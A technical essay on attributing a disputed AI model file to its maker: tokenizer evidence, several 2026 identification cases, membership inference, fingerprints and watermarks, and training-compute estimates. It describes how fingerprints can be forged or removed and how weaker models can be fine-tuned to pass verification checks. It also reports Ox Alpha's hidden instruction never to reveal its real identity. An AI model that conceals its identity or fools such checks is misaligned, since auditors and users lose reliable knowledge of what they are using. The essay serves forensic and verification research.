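Some rare tokens can reveal differences between the text used to build a tokenizer and the text used to train the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes *glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that make a model's output erratic. They arise when a string is common enough in the tokenizer's text to become a token but so rare in the model's training text that the model learns almost nothing about it. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), many of the 141 glitch tokens that researchers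 had found in GPT-2's vocabulary never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of that model's training text.

Examiners can find undertrained tokens from the weights alone. *From Where Words Come* (2026) looks at the most poorly trained 2 per cent of tokens in three open-weight coding models. In StarCoder2, 44 per cent of these tokens come from variable names in code, apparently because a few large code repositories dominated the text used to build the tokenizer. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most are words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

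Undertrained tokens, which the model rarely or never saw in training, can help check the source's story. If the source says the accused built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same text, a large block of undertrained tokens from one language or subject would suggest that the tokenizer came from somewhere else. This check is fairly weak, because an honest developer might filter the data after building the tokenizer. The pattern of undertrained tokens is harder to copy than the vocabulary because it also depends on the model's training data. However, a forger who started from someone else's weights would also copy that model's pattern.

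### Composer 2

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. The launch post presented it as Cursor's own new model and named no outside base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A developer who posts as Fynn passed the tool's network traffic through a proxy server on his own machine and within hours found the model's identifier, which contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

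The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees, who examined Cursor's model themselves, with finding the connection. The model's tokenizer matched Kimi's, as expected, since developers who continue training a model usually keep its tokenizer. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and one of its founders, Aman Sanger, called the omission a mistake. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes two further stages of training, first on mostly code and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

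So the clues led to the right base model. But Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi's original training, and that the rest came from Cursor's own training. If Composer 2 had been the disputed file, an examiner who traced the tokenizer to Moonshot, and so to China, would have blamed China for training done mostly by an American company.

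The identifier was convincing mainly because of the circumstances. An operator can give a model any label, but Cursor had no reason to invent an embarrassing one, and it soon confirmed that the label was accurate. Someone forging evidence against the accused would have a reason to invent such a label, so examiners should give no weight to a name in a planted file's settings.

### Token counts from outside

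Examiners might want to compare the disputed file with a model that the accused offers only as an online service. They can't see that model's merge list, but such services usually report how many tokens each request used. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) used these counts to study Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without a developer's name.

Xi sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and to known models and compared the token counts. If two models share a tokenizer, the difference between their counts should be constant, because the operator's hidden instructions add a fixed number of tokens to every request. For GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the difference was 75 tokens on every text in the main set. Three unrelated models also gave constant or nearly constant differences, but only on short questions. For one of them, the difference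 was also 75 at first, but it ranged from 69 to 77 over the full set of texts. Using only short questions, Xi would have found three false matches alongside the two true ones, GLM-5.3 and its predecessor GLM-5.2, which share a tokenizer.

The match with GLM was correct, but not everyone continued to accept it. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a newsletter item from that August, reports that early tokenizer evidence pointed to Zhipu. Speculation then moved to Microsoft after a claim that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer. OODA Loop reports that Z.ai confirmed within days that the model was its own. Developers borrow tokenizers so freely that the cl100k_base claim, even if it had been true, would have been a poor reason to suspect an American company.

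### Was a particular text in the training data?

The accuser might argue that the model learned from text that only the accused had, such as unpublished government documents. Testing whether particular text was in a model's training data is called *membership inference*. Most such tests rely on the fact that models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not.

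For large language models, the difference is usually too small to be useful. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) concludes that the existing tests were about as good as random guessing. Jain and colleagues cite a similar finding for models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They also cite a finding that some reported successes arose because the texts inside and outside the training data differed in other ways. If all the outside texts were newer, for example, a test might only be detecting their age.

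Testing a whole dataset at once works better because many tiny differences add up. *LLM Dataset Inference* reports that this can detect small differences with few false alarms, but it requires comparison text from the same source that is known to be absent from the training data. For government documents, probably only the accused could supply such text, and it would have little reason to.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. A test can prove that a model trained on some text only if one can show that it would rarely give the same result for a model that had not. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the large model without the text, which is far too expensive, and outsiders don't know what else was in the training data anyway. A test may therefore give a striking score whose false-alarm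 rate nobody can work out.

Zhang and colleagues see three sounder ways to get proof. The first is a *canary*, a random string that someone adds to the data before training. Suppose a data owner picks one string at random from 1,000 equally plausible ones and publishes it with the data. A model that wasn't trained on that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than each of the other 999. The second way, watermarked text, works on a similar principle. The third is *extraction*, getting the model to reproduce a passage that it could hardly produce without having trained on it.

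An accuser would struggle to get a canary into the data for a secret run. It could put canaries on public web pages and hope that the accused collected them, but every other developer who collected those pages would have them too. Extracting training data from the model seems more promising. If the model reproduced several pages of an unpublished ministry report word for word, I would consider it settled that somebody had trained it on that report. This wouldn't prove that the ministry had done so, because anyone with a copy, such as an intelligence service that had stolen the report, could train a model on it just as well.

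### What a knowledge cutoff can date

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training text ends, or nearly ends. If the model in the disputed file gives correct details of many unpredictable events from June, with no access to a search tool, some of its training took place after those events. The cutoff doesn't show how long after, because a developer can train a model next year on last year's text. An old cutoff therefore doesn't clear the accused. A recent cutoff doesn't help the accuser much either, because someone can add recent knowledge to an old model with little compute.

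A model can go through another full stage of training, possibly a prohibited one, while its knowledge cutoff stays the same. For example, Zhipu made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training. Xi notes that when users tested how recent Ox Alpha's knowledge was, the results pointed to the base checkpoint, not the newer version built on it.

Examiners should test a model's training-data cutoff by asking about events, since training or hidden instructions can set the date the model gives. The boundary will be blurred, because people keep writing about an event for years and the training data has little coverage of the last months before the cutoff.

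The tokenizer can also give an earliest possible date for the model. If its vocabulary includes a product name that nobody used before 2026, the developer must have built the tokenizer in 2026 or later. An old vocabulary doesn't show that the model is old, because developers keep tokenizers for years. OpenAI, for example, reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3.

A third party can make a model appear newer by training it on recent text. Making it appear older would require removing knowledge it already has or training from scratch on old text, which would cost much more.

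### When shared data looks like shared ancestry

Independently trained models can resemble each other because they learned from the same text. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured the strength of this effect by giving 32 open-weight models 250 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a capital city, and recording the 20 most likely next tokens at a layer close to each model's output. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists with 13 tokens in common score 0.48, and two with 7 in common score 0.21.

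Some tokens rank highly whatever the prompt, so Wu and colleagues also give a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap between answers to different prompts:

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
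| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models trained separately on the same data were thus more alike, on average, than the fine-tuned models and their bases, even though they shared no weights. But there are only three pairs in each group, and the scores overlap. The three fine-tuned models, which scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29 with their bases, were all heavily retrained distillations of DeepSeek's R1. Lighter fine-tuning preserves much more of the resemblance. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 0.81 with its own instruction-following version. The results show that models with no common ancestor can score 0.48, but not that shared data generally matters more than shared weights.

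The three identical-data pairs all came from Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, so they also shared a developer and a tokenizer. Wu and colleagues therefore compared Pythia with models that other organisations trained on the Pile. Models from Cerebras, a chip company, used a different tokenizer and training recipe but still had a corrected score of 0.35 with Pythia, compared with 0.15 for unrelated pairs. Both scores are based on the models' final outputs.

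A strong resemblance between the disputed file and the accused's public models therefore has at least two possible explanations. The accused may have made both, or someone else may have trained the file on much the same text. Large developers all draw on the public web, so a third party could produce the resemblance by accident. It could also do so deliberately if it had the data.

The score also does not show how much training took place. Two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25 after 0.7 per cent of their training. At that point, they ranked the correct answer among their top 20 tokens for only 2 per cent of the factual prompts. Wu and colleagues recommend the method for narrowing down a list of candidates and say the score should not be used alone as proof of a training history. When they used the method to identify the base models of five DeepSeek distillations, the right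 one was always among the top two but came first only once.

### The model's own name

Asking a model who made it is the most obvious test, and probably the least reliable. Like any other answer, the name it gives depends on its training and on any instructions the operator has placed before the conversation. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a company blog post, reproduces Ox Alpha's hidden instructions, which required the model to call itself only "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation, and never to identify itself as another model. Xi counts about 300 attempts by users to make it reveal its real identity, none of which produced a credible answer.

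Examiners with the file can run the model without any hidden instructions, but its answer about who made it may still be wrong. Xi reports that GLM models running on users' own machines sometimes identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model. Two likely reasons are that the web now contains many chatbot conversations and that developers sometimes train on other models' outputs. A model that names a company in the accused state as its maker could therefore come from anywhere.

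A name is the easiest trace for a third party to copy, and a forger would be strongly tempted to copy it. But a state hiding a prohibited run would have good reason to keep its name out of the model. A planted file might therefore be more likely than a genuine one to name the accused.

A developer can rename a model more easily than it can control the model's habits. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked models trivial questions with one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models favour different answers, so the frequencies can be used to identify them. The method could not distinguish one flagship model sold under a proprietary brand from an open-weight Qwen model. However, it needs a reference model for comparison, and distillation could presumably transfer some of these habits to another developer's model.

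### Hunter Alpha

Several weak clues together led people to mistake Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek's forthcoming V4. When the model appeared on 11 March 2026, its profile page listed a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, which matched what Chinese media had reported about V4. The timing also fitted, since V4 was expected as early as April, and the knowledge cutoffs matched.

Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought Hunter Alpha's style of reasoning was probably the strongest sign of who made it. He told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that such a style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect a model's training. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He compared Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's existing models and concluded that it was probably not V4, because it handled tokens differently and its architecture appeared to be different.

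Ozkul was right. On 18 March Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early internal test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro, and OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page now describes it as a test version of that model. The Standard reports that the head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, previously worked at DeepSeek and helped build R1. This might explain the similar reasoning style, since researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs, but nobody has shown that it does. Dewhurst may well have been right that the style reflected the training, but it didn't follow that DeepSeek had trained the model.

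The clues pointing to DeepSeek were also less independent than they looked. Any Chinese company building a large model for the same market in the same months might have chosen a similar size, context length and training text. Examiners who multiplied the odds for each clue as if the clues were independent would have become very confident in the wrong answer.

Ozkul's comparison was more useful because it looked for differences, which can be evidence that a suspect did not make the model even when nobody knows who did. It could not have ruled DeepSeek out completely, because DeepSeek could have changed tokenizers for V4, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o and Anthropic did for Claude 3.

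The guessing stopped after a week because Xiaomi, which had a product to launch and wanted the credit, said it had made the model. If a state truthfully denied making a disputed file, the real maker might have no such reason to come forward.

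## Can a watermark or registered fingerprint identify the maker, and can it be forged?

Tokenizers, rare tokens and knowledge cutoffs are by-products of training. A developer can also deliberately mark a model, or register some peculiarity of it, to recognise copies later. Such a mark can give a company good evidence that somebody copied its model, but it is much weaker evidence that a state made a model it denies making. A forger may be able to put the state's mark into another model, and a state that trains in secret can leave its mark out.

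### Inserted marks and registered fingerprints

One common inserted mark is a set of secret question-and-answer pairs. The developer fine-tunes the model to give a particular unexpected answer to each question, and later puts the same questions to a suspicious model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany. They inserted 24,576 such pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could, with little loss of quality.

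More pairs make a chance match less likely. For each question, the software picks the marked answer at random from k sensible but less likely candidates. Suppose the developer tests M pairs and claims the model if more than m answers match. The probability of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is then at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With 100 pairs, three candidates for each answer and a threshold of 60 matches, the bound is about 7 in 10 million. It holds only while the choice of answers stays secret, so it doesn't cover a model whose maker has seen the pairs.

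A developer can also train a statistical signal into the weights. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, differently at each step of the text. The developer trains the model to favour green tokens slightly, perhaps only when it writes in French. Only someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 250 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 330 would be 5.8 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance about three times in a billion.

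This signal can lower the quality of a model's writing. Hwang and colleagues re-examined a marked Llama model whose accuracy on French benchmarks had fallen only from 64 to 61 per cent. They found that another language model's average rating of its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73. They propose favouring green tokens only where they are already nearly as likely as the model's first choice. This weakens the signal in each answer, but a developer can add it up over many answers.

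The alternative is to find a mark in a finished model without changing its weights. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for strange strings of tokens to which a model reliably gives the same response. Fine-tuning data almost never contains anything like these strings, so further training tends not to change the responses. The developer publishes a hash of each string and its response before releasing the model, and reveals the originals only in a dispute. The weight comparisons that examiners use to look for a parent model are also fingerprints, but nobody has to register them in advance.

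### How a developer claims a model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reduced 16 published schemes, 11 with inserted marks and five with found ones, to a common procedure. Its parties are an accuser, a suspect and a judge. Their accuser is a developer who says that someone stole its model, so *claimant* is a clearer word here. The procedure runs as follows:

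1. The claimant prepares a *trigger set* for its own model. This is a list of inputs with the answers that its model and any copies should give, but that other models should not.
2. It publishes a commitment to its identity, its model and the trigger set, with a timestamp that the judge can verify.
3. When it finds a suspicious model, it opens the commitment and shows the judge the trigger set.
4. The judge runs the trigger set on both models. Each must give the marked answer more often than a threshold that the judge fixed beforehand.
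5. The judge checks that the claimant's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

The timestamp stops anyone from taking an existing model, finding or adding a mark, and claiming to have made the model first. It is harder to set the threshold for how often a model must give the marked answer to count as a copy. Liu and colleagues tested one scheme on small photographs and found that unrelated models gave the marked answer up to 10 per cent of the time, and stolen copies at least 48 per cent. A threshold of 10 per cent would catch nearly every thief but accuse some innocent developers, while one of 48 per cent would protect the innocent but let a thief escape by modifying the copy a little more. Liu and colleagues consider the midpoint, 29 per cent, the most sensible choice.

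### False claims against independent models

Most of these schemes assume an honest claimant and a dishonest suspect. Liu and colleagues considered the reverse. Their dishonest claimant prepares its trigger set before the suspect's model exists, so its timestamp is valid. The set consists of *adversarial examples*, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Images that fool one classifier often fool others trained for the same task, so independent models will make the same mistakes as the claimant's model and look like stolen copies.

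They tried this against six schemes, using models trained on small photographs, on ten classes of larger ones and on celebrity faces. They also targeted Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its architecture or training data. The table gives the Rekognition results, with the schemes under the short names that Liu and colleagues use:

| Scheme | What the mark consists of | Rekognition's score (%) | Midpoint threshold (%) |
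|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Unusual images with random wrong labels | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| EWE | Marked images tied closely to the ordinary training data | 68.0 | 2.9 |
| Li (b) | Marked images that look like ordinary ones | 68.4 | 55.5 |
| DAWN | Wrong answers that a service gives to a few of its users' queries | 68.0 | 26.0 |
| Lukas | Images meant to fool only one model and its copies | 68.4 | 28.5 |
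| DI | Signs that a model learned from the claimant's training data | 99.9 | 14.1 |

The DI row shows a standardised effect size, and the other rows show the share of trigger images that got the marked answer. Under every scheme, the judge would have ruled that Amazon's model was a stolen copy of a small classifier trained by the researchers. The false claims also passed the midpoint threshold in every test on the other models. With the threshold set to favour the suspect most, the false claims failed against Li (b) on both sets of photographs and against DAWN in one setting, but otherwise succeeded. Making a trigger set took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, not counting training a few helper models.

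A judge can guard against false claims by training some unrelated models and rejecting any trigger set that also flags them as copies. Liu and colleagues think this is more effective than asking the claimant to prove that it followed the rules, though a claimant who can query the judge's models might learn to make trigger sets that pass the check. Developers can also make their own models harder to fool. In one test, this cut the false claimant's score from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent.

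### A fixed target

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in methods that look for similar outputs instead of shared mistakes. If the claimant picks images so easy that every competent model labels them very confidently, unrelated models look alike. For one such method, this reduced the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 between a model and its real copies.

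They blame the freedom these methods give the claimant, who can count almost any shared behaviour as a match. In FIT-Print, the developer must register a specific pattern, such as a small logo of 256 black or white squares. The developer then adjusts a set of test images until its own model's responses to them reproduce the logo. The judge looks for that logo in the suspect model's responses and allows up to 31.6 per cent of the squares to be wrong. A random pattern would come that close less than once in a billion tries.

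FIT-Print recognised all 48 copied or modified models in the main experiment and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. The older methods that query a model from outside wrongly matched between 4 and 40 per cent of the independent models. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest developer who tunes the test images on other people's models as well as its own. The logo still did not appear in independent models.

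This is a good answer to the attack by Liu and colleagues, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee against false claims. The one-in-a-billion figure assumes random test images, and a dishonest developer would choose them carefully. Their method also requires a trusted institution to register models and patterns, and none exists yet.

### What researchers have shown for language models

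Nearly all of these experiments used image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Shao and colleagues also tested FIT-Print on two small, older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, and between 0 and 19 per cent of the pattern came out wrong. They measured how accurately the pattern could be recovered, but did not test whether a dishonest developer could find it in someone else's model.

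In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) forged evidence for a false claim that two unrelated large language models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, were related. They attacked a version of HuRef that compares models using both their attention weights and a piece of input text. By searching for text that made the two models look alike, they raised the similarity score from 28 to 95 per cent without changing either model.

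A dishonest party might not need to search. It could run REEF, the comparison of internal activity, on several datasets and report only the highest scores. Zhang, Xu and Zheng also used REEF on Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models. The scores were between 0.19 and 0.24 on one set of questions, but between 0.59 and 0.68 on a set of sentences from film reviews.

Examiners can prevent this by choosing the text themselves, after both sides have handed over their models. They can also use a test that takes no input, such as Zhang, Xu and Zheng's SELF, which computes a short summary from the attention weights alone. SELF placed all seven models well outside its threshold for relatedness.

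Removing a mark is a separate problem from forging one. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that ten recent fingerprinting schemes for language models are vulnerable to removal. The absence of the accused's mark from a disputed file is therefore poor evidence that the accused did not make it.

### Framing a state is a different kind of forgery

Defences against false ownership claims don't help much against forgery in a treaty dispute. A dishonest claimant in an ownership dispute wants its own mark to turn up in a model that somebody else made, whereas a forger in a treaty dispute wants the accused's mark to turn up in a model that the accused did not make.

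A timestamp stops a claimant from inventing a mark after the event, but it doesn't stop a forger from planting a mark that the accused registered honestly years before the disputed file appeared. Testing the judge's unrelated models wouldn't expose the forgery either, because the mark is distinctive and those models would fail the trigger set. FIT-Print makes it hard to find a chosen pattern in a model that the claimant can't change, but a forger has the weights and can change them freely.

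*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) presents a way to train a statistical signal into a model and acknowledges that someone could use it to mark a model they do not own. It argues that a mark alone would not settle ownership in court, where the owner would usually also need training-data records, compute logs or electricity bills. An honest company can produce these for its own model, but a state accused of a run that never happened cannot clear itself by having no such records, because a guilty state would also present none.

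The closest experiment to framing is about commercial fraud. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) considers a company that sells access to an expensive model but secretly runs a cheaper one. Customers might check by sending test questions and comparing the answers with those of the real model. The researchers fine-tuned weaker models to pass such checks while remaining about as useful as before. A forger who wanted a file to behave like the accused's model would have much the same task.

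Their theoretical analysis suggests that a small adjustment to a weaker model can't reproduce a stronger model's behaviour on every possible input. The imitation works because customers can ask only a limited set of questions and use only a simple program to judge the answers. Examiners who have the file can ask as many questions as they like, on subjects the forger did not expect. Lineage tests should also identify the weaker model underneath. A forger could avoid that second problem by training a model from scratch to imitate the accused's, but this would cost much more.

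### Marks that arrive with the training data

Another model can also pick up the accused's mark without anyone inserting it. Tsai and colleagues cite work on "radioactive" text, which is watermarked output that leaves a detectable trace in any model later trained on it. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) had already used the same effect deliberately, marking an image generator's training images and recovering the marks from the images it produced. The marks often survived even when damage to the generator's weights had visibly spoiled the images.

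Suppose a company in the accused state watermarks everything its chatbot writes. Users post the answers online, and a developer in another country trains a model on web data that includes them. That model might carry a trace of the watermark, although neither the company nor the developer intended it. A forger could get a stronger trace by training mainly on the chatbot's answers, perhaps without learning the secret key.

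A statistical watermark in the disputed file could therefore mean that the accused made the model, or only that the model was trained on text the accused's model had written. The strength of the signal might help examiners tell these apart, but they would need to know how strong it is in each case. Secret question-and-answer pairs are less likely to spread through such text, since ordinary users would rarely ask the exact questions.

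### The Edinburgh study of image generators

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) tested framing directly, but on image generators. These generators leave faint patterns in their output, such as unusual textures or frequencies, and several methods use the patterns to tell which generator made an image. Yao and Juarez attacked 14 such methods, using images of faces from 12 generators. They made changes too small to see, either to stop a method from naming the right generator (*removal*) or to make it name a particular wrong one (*forgery*).

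Removal was easier than forgery. Attackers with full access to the identification method often succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, and those with much less access often succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time. Ordinary edits such as compression and blurring were sometimes enough. Forgery success depended heavily on access. Attackers who could see inside the method succeeded on at least 97 per cent of images against four of the 14 methods, but on fewer than 20 per cent against seven others. Attackers who knew only how the method worked, and had to build their own imitation, never averaged more than 26 per cent.

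The number of suspects explains part of this difference. An attacker can remove a fingerprint by pushing the image towards any of 11 wrong generators, while a forger has to reach one in particular. With only two candidates, removal and forgery are the same task. Forgery would therefore be easier in an inquiry that considers only the accused and one named rival than in one that considers every plausible developer.

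The averages also hide differences between generators. According to a University of Edinburgh announcement from March 2026, half of the generators were vulnerable to forgery, which someone could use to blame legitimate companies for harmful images. In the paper, the fingerprints that were hardest to remove tended to be the easiest to forge.

The success rates don't apply to a file of weights. Yao and Juarez altered individual finished images and did not change the generators that made them. Examiners with the disputed file can generate new output, so a forger would have to change the model itself in a way that affected all its output. Yao and Juarez also worked from a fixed list of 12 candidates, which a treaty dispute would not have.

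They also found, more generally, that the methods that were most accurate on untouched images were often among the easiest to attack, and that none was both accurate and robust in every setting. So a low error rate on untouched samples, which is what most developers of these methods report, is a poor guide to how a method will perform when somebody is trying to fool it. Yao and Juarez add that forensic methods can rarely be kept secret. Secrecy would be especially difficult for a treaty body, because the accused would want to know how the examiners had reached their result.

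### Public marks and secret marks

If the accused has published its mark, examiners can look for it without anyone's help. But anyone who has the mark's question-and-answer pairs can fine-tune another model to give the same answers. A match therefore shows little more than that the file's maker knew about the mark.

A secret mark would be hard to forge, so a match would be much stronger evidence. But examiners can't check for one unless the accused gives them the pairs or the key, and a guilty state would incriminate itself by doing so. It could refuse, or it could supply pairs that it knows the file will fail. If the accused had earlier committed to hashes of its pairs, examiners could detect substitutes because the hashes would not match. But the accused could still refuse to reveal the real pairs, and it might never have put them into a secret model.

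Keeping the key secret may not prevent forgery either. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes several ways to copy an image watermark onto other pictures, one of which needs only a single marked image. It is less clear whether a similar method would work on marks in language models, but anyone can study the marked output that developers release.

As a compromise, developers could deposit their marks with a neutral body, such as the technical body in the MIRI draft. Examiners could then test a file without asking the accused. This would work for declared models and files made from them, but not for a secret model that never had a mark. The deposits would also contain the information needed to forge the marks, so states would have to trust the custodian with them, and anyone who stole them could frame every developer on the list.

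Each dispute would also use up some of the marks. Nasery and colleagues advise developers to assume that a pair becomes public once tested, because whoever runs the suspicious model sees the question. Examiners can avoid that leak by running the file on their own machines, but the accuser is unlikely to accept a negative result without seeing the questions. A developer with 24,576 pairs who used 100 in each dispute would have enough for about 245 disputes. Earlier methods allowed at most a few hundred pairs, enough for only a handful of disputes.

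An innocent state might sometimes gain by cooperating. Suppose a company in the accused state released a model with 1,000 secret pairs, and 50 of them later became public. The disputed file gives the marked answer for 48 of the public pairs but for only 13 of the other 950. A file made from the released model should have kept both groups about equally well, because publishing a pair doesn't affect whether it survives further training. The rate for the unpublished pairs is about 1.4 per cent, which is the average probability that Nasery and colleagues' model gave to the marked answers before they were inserted. Somebody probably trained the public pairs into a different model.

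The company could show this by opening its old commitment and letting examiners confirm that all 1,000 pairs work on the released model. A guilty state could produce the same pattern by putting only the public pairs into its secret model, so that it would look like the victim of a forgery. That would be a strange risk to take, since examiners would have no fingerprint to find if the state left out every pair.

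## How much training compute does the file imply?

Even if examiners knew who had made the disputed file, the accuser would still have to show that the training run was larger than the agreement allowed. Training compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it processed during training. Examiners can measure the size from the file, but nothing in it reliably indicates the amount of text. Researchers have tried to estimate the amount of training from some of the measurable properties that change as a model trains, but there appears to be no published method that recovers the training compute of an unknown language model with a tested error rate.

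### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model processes a token by multiplying numbers by its weights and adding up the results. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this *forward pass* costs about 2 FLOP per weight. Training adds a *backward pass*, which works out how to change the weights. It consists of two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the prediction error depends on each weight, and the other finds how it depends on the numbers that entered each layer, which the layer before needs for its own correction. The backward pass therefore costs about 4 FLOP per weight, and the total is 6. For N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is

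C ≈ 6 × N × D

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict how models scale, uses this factor of 6. So does Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. For a mixture-of-experts model, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page counts only the active experts.

Examiners can count the weights directly. The number of experts each token uses is a setting stored beside the weights, which someone could have altered. Examiners can check the setting by trying several values, because the model should work best with the one its developer used in training.

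The simple rule leaves out the compute used to compare each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the text's length. *ScAn-Bench* gives a fuller formula that includes it. In a layer of width 4,096 with 14,336 hidden units, these comparisons add about 14 per cent to the compute per token if the training texts are 4,096 tokens long. At 131,072 tokens, the total is more than five times the simple estimate. The file may include the maximum text length the model accepts, but not how many of the training texts were that long. Developers usually use very long texts only in a late and fairly short stage of training, so the simple rule is probably not far off for most models.

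### Three trillion tokens or fifteen?

The model in the running example has 30 billion active parameters, so each training token cost about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP:

| Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with a limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 600 billion | 1.1 × 10^23 | Below |
| 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | Below |
| 5.6 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | At the limit |
| 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Above |

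The accusation therefore depends on whether the model processed more than about 5.6 trillion tokens. All four amounts are plausible. The first follows a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found to be close to the most efficient use of compute for GPT-like models. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run than a large one with less.

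A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, describe eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The largest processed 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 870 per parameter, and used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest used more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it processed 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Another processed about 10 trillion tokens by repeating the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Because data can be repeated in this way, even a complete list of a model's training texts would not be enough to determine its training compute.

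A developer that releases a model's weights may disclose nothing about the tokens used to train it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists the training details of Mistral's open model as undisclosed. The other standard way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, but a weights file contains none of these figures.

### Working back from the loss

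A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and data, and the formulas that describe this are called *scaling laws*. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, use a common form, which with its constants written out is

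L = L₀ + a / D^μ + b / N^ν

L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and the dataset became. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to models whose training is known. In principle, an examiner could then count N in the disputed file, measure L and solve for D.

More data changes the loss of a heavily trained model very little. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang et al., 2024) fits a scaling law to the Pythia models. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the law predicts a loss of 2.596 after 3 trillion training tokens and 2.594 after 15 trillion. These figures are a long extrapolation, because the Pythia models have at most 12 billion parameters and were trained on only 300 billion tokens. Other published scaling laws would give a gap of a few hundredths, but even that is small compared with the effect of other factors on the loss.

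One of these is the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and the loss then drops. Qiu and colleagues found that the formula above fitted their models well at a constant learning rate but failed under most of the schedules that lower it. Changing only the random seed also shifted the loss. Their models were of the type used for language, but they were small, with 10 to 80 million parameters, and were trained on images and chess games. The learning-rate problem also occurs in large models, however.

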